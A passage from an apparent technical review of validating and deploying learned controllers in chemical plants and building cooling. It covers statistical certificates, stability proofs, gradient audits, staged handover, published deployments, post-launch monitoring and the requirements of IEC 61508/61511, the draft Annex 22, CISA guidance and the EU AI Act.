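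They checked two properties, the limits and a stability condition, which required ln(2 × 10⁶)/10⁻⁴ = 145,087 runs without a failure. *Artificial-reference tracking MPC with probabilistically validated performance on industrial embedded systems* (2025) extends this kind of test to choosing among several controllers. Comparing several finalists on the same runs needs a further correction. With a union bound, 18 finalists would need about 174,000 runs each, a fifth more than a single controller needs.

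The confidence level applies to the simulator. Xie and colleagues used the same reactor equations and parameters in every run, with measurement noise inside a fixed range. A fouled cooling jacket would change how the reactor behaves, and more runs of the same simulation wouldn't reveal that effect.

### Stability proofs for neural controllers

A mathematical proof can cover infinitely many starting states, which no number of simulated runs can do. Stability proofs usually rely on a Lyapunov function, a quantity similar to stored energy that is zero at the target and positive elsewhere. If the controller makes this quantity fall at every step, the plant returns to the target. *Hyperlyve* (2026) points out that checking this decrease at sampled states doesn't guarantee it at the states in between.

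Calafiore and El Ghaoui (2026), in *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers*, give such a proof for a linear plant, x_{k+1} = Ax_k + Bu_k. They write the neural controller as linear equations joined to a simple nonlinear function. The output of that function always lies between two straight lines through the origin. Software then searches for a matrix P and a factor ρ below 1 for which

$$x_k^{\top}Px_k\le \rho^{2k}\,x_0^{\top}Px_0$$

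holds for any function between those lines. A further check confirms that the controller gives exactly one output for each measurement. The engineer accepts the trained controller only if the checks succeed. A failed search doesn't prove that the controller is unstable, because the method allows for many functions that the controller doesn't use.

Their fully certified example has a single state. Its next deviation from the target is 1.2x + u, where x is the current deviation and u is the control input, so without control the deviation grows by 20% per step. The certificate limits the total cost to 1.30 times the square of the starting deviation, while the exact factor is 1.07. It also implies that the deviation shrinks by more than half at each step.

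The proof assumes that A and B are known exactly and never change, and that nothing disturbs the plant. Calafiore and El Ghaoui list disturbances and robustness margins as open problems. In their example, the controller applies u = −1.2174x. If the actuator had twice its modelled effect, the next deviation would be 1.2x − 2.4348x, or about −1.23x, so the deviation would grow in size by 23% per step even though the certificate would still be correct for the model.

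If the actuator limits u to at most 1 in either direction, no controller can bring back a deviation above 5, because the plant adds more than 1 to it at each step. For an unstable plant like this one, the engineer has to separately verify the range of starting states from which recovery is possible. Stability also doesn't guarantee that a temperature stays within its limit on the way back to the target.

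Other methods weaken the assumption of an exact linear plant. Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026), in *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, include disturbances and model uncertainty, and certify regions up to 78 times larger than a more conventional method does. But a nonlinear model can still be wrong. In one benchmark from *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), participants must prove stability for a small flying vehicle whose equations have been replaced by a neural network trained to approximate them. A successful proof applies to that network and does not account for how it differs from the vehicle.

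Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026), in *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, come closer to process control. They first design an MPC that tolerates errors of up to ε in its own output, then train a neural network to copy it within that error. The copy inherits the MPC's stability and its protection of the limits. To prove that the error stays below ε between training points, they need a training point within a distance of

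$$\delta=\frac{\varepsilon-\varepsilon_D}{L_{\text{MPC}}+L_{\text{NN}}}$$

of every state. Here ε_D is the largest error at the training points, and the two L values limit how fast each controller's output can change. The nearby point must also belong to the same smooth region of the MPC's control law.

The number of training points grows very quickly with the number of state variables. Suppose each variable runs from 0 to 1, ε is 0.05, ε_D is 0.01 and the L values add up to 4. Then δ is 0.01, and a regular grid needs 50 points per variable. A reactor with four state variables, like the one in the study's simulation, needs 6.25 million points. A grid over the 82 variables of the simulated Column A is impossible. The proof also requires a known, smooth plant model, a true bound on disturbances and correct L values, which the engineer may only be able to estimate.

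### Auditing the surrogate's response to actions

A stability proof assumes the plant model is correct, whereas a gradient audit tests part of that model. Many learned controllers are trained by following the surrogate's gradient, which is the predicted change in cost for a small change in action. If the gradient has the wrong sign, as in the heating example, training makes the controller worse.

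Kong and Fresca (2026), in *Audited Gradients, Anchored Policies*, measure the true gradient with a trusted simulator. They start it twice from the same state, once with the action slightly raised and once with it slightly lowered, and divide the difference in cost J by the size of the change:

$$g_i=\frac{J(x,a+\epsilon e_i)-J(x,a-\epsilon e_i)}{2\epsilon}$$

Here e_i selects one of the actions. They repeat this for every action, in states the surrogate didn't train on. The surrogate passes if its gradients have a correlation of at least 0.70 with the measured ones, match their sign in at least 70% of cases, and have a median correlation per actuator of at least 0.50. These thresholds are empirical, and no theorem links them to the quality of the finished controller.

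In one test, three rotating cylinders had to reduce drag and sideways force in a simulated flow. A surrogate predicted the cost with a correlation of 0.9996, but its gradient correlation was only 0.459, so it failed the audit. For comparison, Kong and Fresca built a simple control law from it, and the cost rose by 18.0%. The same kind of law cut the cost by 16.0% when built from a surrogate that passed. This is strong evidence that the audit can detect a fault that forecast accuracy does not reveal, although fluid flows are very different from a chemical plant.

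A surrogate that passes the audit can still produce a poor controller. For a single rotating cylinder, a surrogate had a gradient correlation of 0.996, yet unrestricted training through it made the control objective 0.5% worse than with no control. The resulting controllers applied their strongest rotation at the wrong point in the wake's regular oscillation, at phases of 77° to 122° instead of the 124° to 163° that the measured gradient indicated. Keeping the controller close to a simple law fitted to the audited gradient prevented this.

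A pass also applies only near the actions tested. On a chaotic equation, a gradient model passed the audit around the actions of a fixed reference controller. But the correlation fell to about zero around the actions of two controllers built from the model, and their costs were more than six times that of a standard method. A third controller also failed the audit around its own actions but performed nearly as well as the standard method once its sensor readings were filtered. A failed audit is therefore a reason to investigate but doesn't prove that the controller is bad.

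The audit, like the response gain from the heat-pump study, needs several runs from exactly the same state, so on a distillation column it would require a mechanistic simulator. Any error in how that simulator responds to reflux or boiling rate would carry over into the audit. The amount of computing is moderate. Auditing 20 states with two inputs and a 30-minute horizon takes 80 runs, or 40 hours of simulated operation.

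Correlation and sign don't measure the size of the response. A surrogate that predicts twice the true effect of every action can pass with a perfect score, but a controller that relies on it may move the valves only half as far as needed. The response gain would reveal that error, so an engineer should calculate it from the same pairs of runs. The engineer should also repeat both checks around the finished controller's actions, since it will take those on the plant.

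## Going live in stages

A controller can be certified in a simulator without ever moving a real valve. Shadow mode also leaves feedback and switching untested. Engineers therefore hand over control gradually, so that early mistakes are small and easy to reverse.

### Four stages from advice to continuous running

No study has established the best schedule. The one below is a suggested starting point for a distillation column:

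| Stage | Entry test | Shortest duration | Stop rule | Who may reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator approves each action | Clean shadow trial, correct response to test moves, working fallback | Three months | A proposal that would have broken a safety limit | The operator on shift, by rejecting the action |
| Automatic action within narrow limits | An explanation for every common type of rejection, smooth handover in both directions | Three weeks without a failure | Any breach of a limit, or forecast errors well above those in shadow mode | Any operator can stop it, and a control engineer restarts it |
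| Wider limits | Clean run at the previous limits, thresholds recalibrated on its data | Three months for each widening | As above, with a return to the previous limits | Any operator can stop it, and control and process engineers agree on the restart |
| Continuous running | Experience of every season and product in the claim | No end date, yearly review | Any breach, or an unexplained change in the monitored figures | Any operator can stop it, and the plant manager approves the restart |

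In the first stage, operators' good judgement can hide the software's errors. If they reject three unsafe proposals in 1,000 and carry out the rest safely, the plant has a perfect record, but the software acting alone would have caused three failures, so those three proposals have to count against it. Reviewing every proposal is also tiring, and an operator who starts approving everything no longer catches errors.

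Delay and stability get their first real test when the model acts automatically, because an operator who enters settings by hand slows the loop. The limits should restrict both the size of each step and the total distance from the operator's specification. If the specification for the bottom product is 1% light component, the model might choose targets between 0.8% and 1.2% and move them by up to 0.05 percentage points at a time. Measuring the distance from the last accepted target instead would allow the slow drift that Rosenthal saw on Column A.

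A clean record between 0.8% and 1.2% is little evidence about a target of 1.5%, so each wider range needs its own trial. Widening one limit at a time makes it easier to find the cause of a problem. A plant with several similar units can also put a few under the model's control first.

### From a tolerated failure rate to a number of decisions

Suppose the column gets a new target every five minutes, or 288 a day. The plant tolerates one off-specification incident in 8,640 accepted actions, which is about one a month. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate p is no higher than that, the binomial bound from the calibration section requires

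$$n\ \ge\ \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}\ \approx\ \frac{3}{p}$$

accepted actions without a failure. With p = 1/8,640, n is about 25,900. The trial lasts 90 days if the gate refuses almost nothing and 100 days if it refuses 10% of proposals. A plan that allows for one failure needs about 41,000 accepted actions, or at least 142 days.

Decisions five minutes apart aren't independent, but counting whole days instead gives nearly the same result. It takes 89 clean days to show that at most one day in 30 is bad. As a rule of thumb, a clean trial has to last three times as long as the tolerated interval between failures. The table's three weeks therefore correspond to one failure a week, and its three months to one a month. The trial days also have to be typical of later operation, and 90 summer days don't represent the rest of the year.

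By the same rule, showing that a serious accident happens less than once in 1,000 years would take 3,000 years. A live trial can support claims about product quality and minor upsets, but protection against fires and explosions has to come from the independent trip.

### Reinforcement learning on a distillation column

At a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, a controller supplied by the automation company Yokogawa and trained by reinforcement learning runs a column that purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. The plant belonged to JSR during the first test and now belongs to ENEOS Materials. Operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady and recover as much waste heat as possible, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a conference report sponsored by Yokogawa.

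The companies chose this column because conventional control had not solved the problem there. They trained the controller on a simulator, then checked it against past operating data, including periods when problems had occurred. Yokogawa (2022) lists further checks on live data, including whether veteran operators were satisfied with the controller's instructions. For six months, operators reviewed its advice and manually entered the settings they accepted.

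In January 2022, the controller began moving the valves itself, within rule-based limits and with the plant's alarms and interlocks still active. It ran for 35 days. By the rule of thumb, a 35-day run without a takeover rules out only rates above about one takeover every 12 days.

The accounts of those 35 days differ slightly. Control Global reports no manual takeover, while Yokogawa wrote at the time that "basically, no human intervention was required". In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls operators calling several times to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. An operator who has to call for permission may stop a controller too late, so before a trial starts, the plant should settle the operators' right to stop the controller.

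ENEOS Materials formally adopted the controller after nearly a year of testing. Yokogawa (2023) reported that the controller ran stably while outdoor temperatures varied by about 40°C, and that it used 40% less steam to maintain the liquid level than earlier manual control. The companies made this comparison themselves, and differences in weather or feed may have contributed to the saving. The comparison also doesn't show how the controller would perform against a good MPC.

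Control Global reports that by 2026 the controller had been in routine use for more than four years without model-related problems. If the controller had not changed, four years without problems would support an average rate below one every 16 months. But Yokogawa says that a new version started in April 2022, so the 35-day test and the later record cover different models. The 2023 announcement emphasises that the same model could stay in use after modifications to the plant. Both statements can be true, but a plant's records should list the model version for every period.

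None of these accounts describes a gate that lets the controller itself abstain. The controller has fixed limits, and operators can stop it and return to conventional control.

### Cooling in data centres and commercial buildings

Cooling systems are simpler and less hazardous than most chemical plants, but published accounts of them give more detail on how their learned controllers abstain. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data center cooling and industrial control* (Gasparik, Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes how Google moved from a system that gave operators recommendations in 2016 to one that controlled cooling directly in 2018, after operators complained that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision.

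Every five minutes, neural networks in Google's system predict the energy use of many possible actions. The system discards actions it has low confidence in and checks the others against the operators' limits. The local control system then checks the chosen action again. Operators can return to the older rule-based control at any time. Google deliberately started with narrow limits, which reduced the savings, and planned to widen them later.

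The system could therefore refuse individual actions, but Google didn't publish how often it did so or how often operators switched it off. Reported savings, measured against a historical baseline, rose from 12% to about 30% over nine months. Changing seasons could account for part of that rise. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes that an earlier figure of 40%, from the advice stage, drew criticism for lacking peer review and reproducibility.

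The later trials in commercial buildings used a much better comparison. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) tested a related controller on a university campus and in a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. It controlled 12 settings, including water temperatures and the number of pumps in use. For three months at each site, the learned controller and the existing rule-based one ran the cooling on alternate days. The analysis left out the two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads.

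The learned controller used 9% less energy on the campus and 13% less in the mixed-use building. It stayed within the limits about as often as the old controller. The people who ran the trials worked for Google, DeepMind and Trane, which supplied the building controls, so the results weren't measured independently. Still, the alternating days make the results stronger evidence than a comparison with the previous year would be. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the work as two field experiments, not a broad and lasting rollout.

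The controller's gate checks each action against forecasts from ten neural networks. An action passes if the average forecast plus one standard deviation is within the limit. With an upper limit of 45°F, an average forecast of 44.2°F passes if the standard deviation is 0.5°F but fails if it is 1°F. The old controller takes over if no action passes, if the learned controller breaks a limit by more than a tolerated amount, or if either company is uncomfortable with its recommendations. Only the building's control operator can switch the learned controller on, and after a manual shutdown Trane had to switch it back on by hand.

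At some steps, no action satisfied every limit. Luo and colleagues traced this to conflicts between the limits and worked with Trane to correct them, but they don't report how often it happened. The controller had to stay within 59 limits on its actions and 24 on the plant's measurements. Building managers had never had to write such a list, so some conflicts were probably inevitable, and an approval stage is a low-risk place to find them.

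The trials also confirmed a danger described in the shadow-mode section. Early models ignored the proposed actions almost completely, because the old controller had rarely varied its actions. The team built tests from a few dozen known relationships, such as the change in energy use when one chiller runs instead of two at low load, and used the average result as the main criterion for deploying a new model. Training only on data from the learned controller's operation also helped, even though the old controller had produced about ten times as much data.

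The team retrained the model every day, so the three-month record covers a series of models rather than any single one. A plant that wants to certify a particular model would have to freeze it for the whole trial.

### Other recent deployments

In October 2025, Yokogawa (2025) announced that several reinforcement-learning controllers were directly running acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. The companies introduced them in three phases, each covering more of the process. In initial results, Yokogawa reported that the plant used 10% to 15% less amine (the liquid that absorbs the acid gas) and steam and about 5% less electricity, and that operators intervened manually far less often. A detailed evaluation was still under way, and the announcement gives no baseline period.

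Borouge and Honeywell tried an AI system in live production at a petrochemical complex in Ruwais, Abu Dhabi. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations for Borouge* (2026) says the system makes both recommendations and automated decisions. PROCESS Worldwide's *Borouge Completes Proof of Concept for AI-Powered Autonomous Operations* reports potential gains of up to 20% in efficiency and 20% less downtime, which are projections rather than measured results.

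The oil company ENEOS tested an AI system in a short trial at its Kawasaki refinery before running it continuously. Preferred Networks' *ENEOS and PFN Succeed in Autonomous Operation of Petrochemical Plant* (2021) describes the trial, in which the system controlled a butadiene unit for two consecutive days. Continuous operation there began in January 2023 (Preferred Networks, *ENEOS and PFN Begin Continuous Operation*, 2023). The system now also runs a crude distillation unit, which has 24 key factors to control and 930 sensors (ENEOS, *Automatic plant operation by Artificial Intelligence (AI)*). Charts from ENEOS (2024) show the system keeping a key product property close to its target despite disturbances.

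Some companies stay at the approval stage. Evonik reported in November 2026 that its subsidiary Oxeno uses surrogates at Marl in Germany and Antwerp in Belgium to recommend operating points, while operators make the final decision. The surrogates learned from more than a million simulated scenarios, because past operation covers only a fraction of the possible plant states. Steam use per tonne of product fell by about 6% in the first applications. Simethy and colleagues propose a similar role for their wastewater surrogate, with human review before any change to automatic control.

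| Deployment | Stage | How it can refuse or be stopped | Published frequency | Evidence for savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yokkaichi column | Continuous | Operators can stop it | No takeovers in 35 days | Company, against manual control |
| Google data centres | Automatic, narrow limits (2018) | Drops low-confidence actions, operators can exit | None | Company, against past operation |
| Two commercial buildings | Three-month trials | Automatic and manual return to old controller | None | Developers, alternating days |
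| Fadhili gas plant | Automatic, under evaluation (2025) | Existing safety functions, no abstention described | None | Company, baseline not stated |
| Ruwais complex | Proof of concept | Unclear | Unclear | Projections only |
| Kawasaki refinery | Continuous | Unclear | Unclear | Company, against manual control |
| Marl and Antwerp | Operator approves | Operator can reject advice | None | Company |

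Without refusal rates, outsiders can't tell whether these systems rarely needed their safeguards or relied on them every day. The list is probably also biased towards success, since companies seldom announce trials they abandoned. Jang and colleagues argue that such deployments remain rare because certification is missing. Accounts of the plants that did go live describe staged trials, fixed limits and operators' judgement, but none describes a statistical certificate like the one in the previous section.

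### What to monitor after launch

Four figures give early warning of trouble, and a fall can be as significant as a rise:

| Figure | A rise may mean | A fall may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate | New operating conditions, a faulty sensor | Calmer operation, a frozen sensor, a threshold set too loosely |
| Forecast error while the model is acting | Fouling, a new catalyst, a changed feed | A better model, or smaller moves that are easier to forecast |
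| Time on fallback | Slow repairs, a return rule that is too strict | Faster recovery, or a gate that reopens too soon |
| Operator overrides | A problem the gate misses, or lost trust | Growing trust, or operators who have stopped checking |

The refusal rate and the forecast error are more informative together. If refusals rise while the error stays the same, the plant has probably moved into unfamiliar conditions and the gate is working as intended. A rising error with no change in refusals is more dangerous, because the plant may have changed in a way the gate can't detect. This is a good reason to return to operator approval until someone has found the cause.

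Time on fallback can reveal a problem that doesn't show up in the number of refusals. For example, six ten-minute handovers a day add up to an hour. If the plant still has six handovers a day but spends four hours on the fallback, they now average 40 minutes each, and the engineer should look at what delays the return to the learned model.

Daily handover counts vary too much to act on alone. If independent handovers average six a day, chance produces 12 or more on about one day in 50. A weekly total of 60 or more, when 42 are expected, would occur by chance less than once in 100 weeks. Handovers often come in clusters, though, so the plant should set its alarm levels from its own records.

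The engineer should also compare the learned controller's decisions with what the old controller would have done. When Luo and colleagues did this, they found several cases in which the old controller took an action that the limits blocked for the learned controller. The learned controller would have chosen the same action, so the limits were causing needless refusals. In a chemical plant, a process engineer should confirm that such an action is safe before relaxing the limit.

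Maintenance can suddenly make an accurate model's forecasts wrong. In one building, the temperature sensors inside the chillers read 2°F higher than the main supply sensor. The controller learned that setting a chiller to 47°F would still deliver water at the 45°F limit. If a technician then corrected the chiller sensors, the same setting would deliver water at 47°F until the model had learned the new relationship. Cleaning a heat exchanger can also change its efficiency suddenly. After such work, the model should go back to narrow limits or operator approval until its forecasts match the measurements again.

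Savings are harder to monitor than errors because nobody sees what the plant would have used without the model. One solution is to keep a small part of the alternating-day design and run the fallback on one randomly chosen day in ten. If the model saves 13%, this reduces the average saving by about 1.3 percentage points. The plant can then keep measuring the savings, and the fallback days can also serve as the operators' practice shifts described earlier.

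## What standards and regulators require

Engineers keep refusal logs and error records mainly for their own use, but a safety assessor or a medicines inspector may ask to see them. Assessors and inspectors have no standard written specifically for gates on learned controllers, so they work from general functional safety standards, a draft annex on medicines manufacturing, voluntary guidance from security agencies and the EU's AI Act.

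### Safety integrity levels and the independent trip

Functional safety is the part of plant safety that depends on equipment responding correctly, such as a trip that closes a feed valve when a tank is too full. IEC 61508 is the general international standard for it, and IEC 61511 applies the same approach to the process industries. Both rate a safety function by its safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. If the function is needed no more than once a year, the level limits the probability that it fails when needed. If it is needed more often or operates continuously, the level limits its rate of dangerous failures per hour.

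A plant derives the trip's safety integrity level (SIL) from the risk it wants to reduce. Suppose the controller would let a vessel overpressurise once in 10 years, and the company tolerates a burst once in 200 years. The trip must then fail on no more than one demand in 20, which falls within SIL 1.

That calculation multiplies two rates, so it holds only if the trip fails independently of the controller. Suppose a tenth of the overpressures come from a faulty sensor that the trip also reads. The trip misses all of those, which adds one burst every 100 years and raises the total to one every 69 years. Separation also saves work, because engineers may retrain a learned controller several times a year, and each retraining would mean reassessing the safety system if the trip shared the controller's software.

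A learned controller can undermine the calculation even if it shares nothing with the trip. If it saves energy by running the process closer to the pressure limit, and overpressures now occur once a year, the same trip allows a burst every 20 years. IEC 61511 calls for operators to compare the actual number of demands on a trip with the number in the safety study, so the plant's evidence includes every trip since the learned model took over.

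A plant can claim little risk reduction for the gate itself. Under IEC 61511, it can credit a layer in its ordinary control system with at most a tenfold reduction in dangerous events, and only if the layer is independent of whatever caused the event. A gate that relies on the optimiser's own surrogate would have difficulty meeting that condition. In the Aalborg simulator trials, the segment test only halved the number of unsafe approvals.

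### Thirty-four years without a failure

The rule of thumb for live trials also applies to dangerous failures, if they occur at a constant rate: a clean test has to last about three times the tolerated interval between them. To show with 95% confidence that they occur less than once in 100,000 hours, a plant therefore needs about 300,000 hours, or 34 years, without one. A single failure along the way would extend the test to 54 years. The table applies the same reasoning to each level:

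| Level | Failures on demand, fewer than | Demands without a failure | Dangerous failures, fewer than | Years without a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 | 29 | 1 in 100,000 hours | 34 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 | 299 | 1 in 1 million hours | 342 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 1 in 10 million hours | 3,420 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 1 in 100 million hours | 34,200 |

The SIL 1 rate is also HSE's limit on claims for ordinary control equipment, so SIL 1 begins where those claims end.

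Testing alone can't qualify a calibrated gate for such a rating. Thirty-four identical columns could accumulate the hours in one year, but only if they all ran the same frozen model and thresholds under similar conditions, and any retraining would restart the count. A simulator that runs 1,000 times faster than the plant would need less than two weeks, but the result would be a failure rate for the simulator. The statistical certificates described earlier also fall far short of such a rating, even though many of the unsafe acceptances they permit would break a quality limit without endangering anyone. A joint risk of 1% permits about 1,000 unsafe acceptances in 100,000 hourly decisions.

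Makers of conventional safety equipment also avoid a 34-year wait by pooling failure records for sensors and valves from many sites, building in redundant channels and testing each channel regularly. Because software doesn't wear out, IEC 61508 prescribes development methods for it, including a written specification that engineers can trace through the design to the tests. A learned model is hard to assess this way because much of its behaviour comes from training data rather than a specification.

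### Technical guidance on AI and functional safety

The main international document on this problem is ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence* (2024). It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect AI-controlled equipment, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. A column with a learned controller and a conventional trip is an example of the second case, which is much easier to justify than a learned trip.

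The introduction to the identical Indian edition, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), explains why. Developers can show that a model is compatible with functional safety requirements when a known scientific relationship links its inputs to its outputs, but this is hard when no scientific model exists. By that reasoning, a gate that uses a mechanistic simulator is easier to justify than one that uses a neural surrogate, provided that somebody has compared the simulator with the plant.

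The same introduction warns that continuous learning undermines earlier verification, because the model gradually moves away from the behaviour engineers tested. Learning from common observations can also shift it away from rare but critical conditions. The control measures in TR 5469 include mechanisms that detect when to switch, a supervision function that keeps the system within safe limits, and redundancy. The first two resemble the Simplex architecture and the safety filter.

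TR 5469 is a technical report, which the certification firm Nemko describes as guidance without mandatory requirements. A successor, TS 22440, is in preparation, and its first part is titled "Requirements". The comment period for a committee draft of the third part, which contains examples of application, closed on 11 April 2026. According to BSI, the British standards body, the scope stays the same, with general considerations on how security threats can affect safety. Until the new series appears, anyone who wants a rating for a learned safety function has to argue from IEC 61508 itself.

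### The draft annex for medicines manufacturing

The most specific text on abstention is *Annex 22*, a draft for medicines manufacturers from the European Commission and PIC/S, an international association of medicines inspectorates. Companies that make medicines for the EU market must follow good manufacturing practice (GMP), and *Annex 22* would add GMP rules for AI that directly affects patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It would probably cover a learned controller that sets the temperature of a drug crystalliser.

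The draft covers only frozen models that always give the same output for the same input. Other models, including large language models, "should not be used in critical GMP applications". A Gaussian process or an ensemble with fixed members still qualifies, since the same inputs always give the same forecast and variance. A language model that proposes purity targets, as on Rosenthal's column, does not qualify. On a strict reading, a gate that adjusts its own threshold after every outcome doesn't qualify either. Companies would also have to document each change to a model and justify any decision not to retest it, so retraining daily, as in the commercial cooling trials, would require a documented decision every day.

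The draft's clauses on confidence do not require abstention. During testing, the system should log a confidence score for each prediction where applicable. The company should set a threshold and, if a score is very low, consider whether the model should mark the result "undecided". The draft gives no figure for the threshold or for an acceptable error rate. The logging clause mentions only testing, but a plant that didn't log scores in routine production would find it hard to investigate a bad batch.

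The rules on test data are stricter:

- **Size.** Test data should cover every relevant subgroup, with enough cases in each for adequate statistical confidence. A plant with four products and two types of feed has eight subgroups. Limiting the failure rate of accepted actions to 5% in each takes 59 acceptances without a failure per subgroup, or 472 in total.
- **Independence.** The company should keep test data away from the people who train the model, and record when and how many times anyone used the data. This would reveal the repeated use of a calibration set that makes a threshold look better than it is.
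- **Origin.** PIC/S advises against generated test data and labels unless the company can fully justify them. The clause gives generative AI as its example, but an inspector could reasonably extend it to labels from a mechanistic simulator, on which much of the published evidence for gates depends.
- **Baseline.** A model should perform at least as well as the process it replaces. Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, points out that most organisations have never measured the error rate of the human process. A plant should therefore count its operators' limit violations before the model takes over.

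A company may test a model less thoroughly if an operator makes the final decision, but it should then monitor the operator's training and consistency as it would for any manual process. Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* recounts a consultant's experience of this arrangement failing. A drug company used an AI tool to rate the risk of manufacturing deviations, and quality staff approved every rating. The tool had been trained on data from a sterile manufacturing site. At a packaging site, the words it relied on, such as "sterile", were missing, so it rated every deviation medium or low, including some that deserved a high rating. Each rating looked plausible on its own, and reviewers noticed the error only when they compared several months of results by site. A support check might have made the tool abstain on those cases from the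 start.

Drapeau argues that companies should test whether reviewers catch specific known failures, instead of training them in general awareness of AI. For a column, supervisors could slip faulty proposals into a training simulator. If an operator catches all 29 of 29, supervisors can be 95% confident that the operator misses fewer than 10% of faults of that kind.

The draft drew about 1,300 comments, many apparently in favour of allowing more kinds of AI. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) responded with a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026. According to EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* page for the event, experts were to discuss what evidence would show that guardrails are reliable, how guardrails stay effective when the model changes, and whether some critical decisions should remain off limits whatever the safeguards. Those questions apply with little change to a gate on a column.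 Drapeau infers from the workshop that the exclusion of generative AI may soften, but EMA has not announced this.

On 4 November 2026, Pharmaceutical Online still described Annex 22 as a consultation draft. EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a June meeting, give early 2027 as the planned publication date. A company designing a gate now can use the draft as a guide, but the wording on adaptive models will probably change.

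### Guidance on AI in operational technology

In December 2025, US and Australian agencies, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* with partners in Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK. Operational technology means the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment.

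Much of the advice from CISA and its partners resembles a gate with a fallback. They advise operators to set thresholds at which the plant returns to control without AI, to add the AI system's failure states to existing safety and incident procedures, and to log the AI's decisions under an identity separate from any human or ordinary machine account. They also want operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before anyone notices. They judge that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings.

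The guidance gives no figure for when a plant should return to control without AI, so an assessor can check whether the plant has set a threshold but not whether it is the right one. The guidance also recommends comparing false alarms with the base rate of real problems. For example, if one proposal in 1,000 is unsafe, a gate might catch 90% of the unsafe proposals and refuse 2% of the safe ones. Out of 10,000 proposals, it would refuse 9 unsafe ones and about 200 safe ones, so only about 4% of its refusals would be justified.

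The security agency CISA recommends continuously updating models with new plant data, whereas the medicines inspectors' body PIC/S would exclude models that learn during use. A plant can satisfy both by retraining a copy of the model offline, testing it and installing it as a new version, much as Lim and colleagues did with their challenger models.

### Which plants the EU AI Act covers

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, and a plant's AI can become high-risk in two ways. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Annex I lists product laws, including those for pressure equipment and equipment used in explosive atmospheres. An AI safety component of a product covered by one of these laws is high-risk if the law requires an outside body to assess the product.

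Refineries and chemical works aren't on the Annex III list, so a learned controller there would normally become high-risk only through a regulated product. Medicines factories aren't listed either, though GMP applies to them. It's unclear whether the list covers wastewater plants. The Act mentions the supply of water, but the EU's law on critical infrastructure treats drinking water and wastewater as different sectors, which suggests that treatment plants like Avedøre aren't covered. An operator should get legal advice before relying on that reading.

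Classification also depends on what the system is for. As adopted in 2024, the Act defines a safety component as one that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property. An optimiser that saves energy has no safety function, and an independent trip should keep its failures from hurting anyone. A gate is harder to classify because it may protect people or only efficiency. If a district heating company tells its assessor that a learned gate protects workers from overpressure, it is describing a safety component. The company has a better argument against high-risk status if the gate protects only efficiency and the trip protects people.

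The duties for high-risk systems include risk management, technical documentation, automatic logging, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. A backup or fail-safe plan is one recognised way to achieve robustness, so a tested fallback controller would help the plant meet that requirement. Companies that use a high-risk system must keep its logs for at least six months, but that is too short for a gate because the logs can't show how it behaves in every season.

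According to the software vendor IntuitionLabs, the high-risk duties start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI in Annex I products. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amendment, postponed the duties to these dates. The definitions above come from the 2024 version, so a plant should check its classification against the amended text.

### Legal force and useful records

The AI Act is binding law, although most of its high-risk duties don't yet apply. IEC 61508 and 61511 are formally voluntary, but HSE uses them as a benchmark for good practice, and US process safety rules require employers to follow recognised good engineering practice. A plant that departs from the standards should expect to explain why its own method is as safe. Annex 22 is still a draft and has no force. Once final, it would also affect factories outside the EU, because manufacturers that export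 to the EU are expected to meet EU GMP, as Drapeau points out. The CISA guidance is explicitly voluntary.

Regulators can act without any AI-specific rule. Drapeau reports that in April 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration sent a warning letter to a drug manufacturer that had used AI-generated specifications and production records without adequate review by its quality unit. The agency cited an existing regulation on that unit's duties.

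A plant can prepare for most of these assessors with one set of records:

| Question an assessor may ask | Record that helps to answer it |
|---|---|
| What is the system for, and where may it operate? | The deployment contract, with its limits and excluded conditions |
| Which version made this decision? | Model, threshold and limit versions, stored with every decision |
| Is the plant still within the tested conditions? | Support scores over time, compared with the calibration set |
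| Did anyone reuse the test data? | Access log and a count of each use |
| Does the fallback take over in time? | Times of refusal and handover, and the closest approach to each limit |
| Does the trip have to act more often than before? | Trip demands before and after the learned model took control |
| Do operators still check proposals? | Approvals, rejections and results on planted faults |

The plant should store refused proposals as well as accepted ones, along with the inputs exactly as they arrived. Without these records, an assessor can't rerun the gate and confirm its decisions. The assessor also needs outcomes measured independently of the gate, such as laboratory results for product purity.
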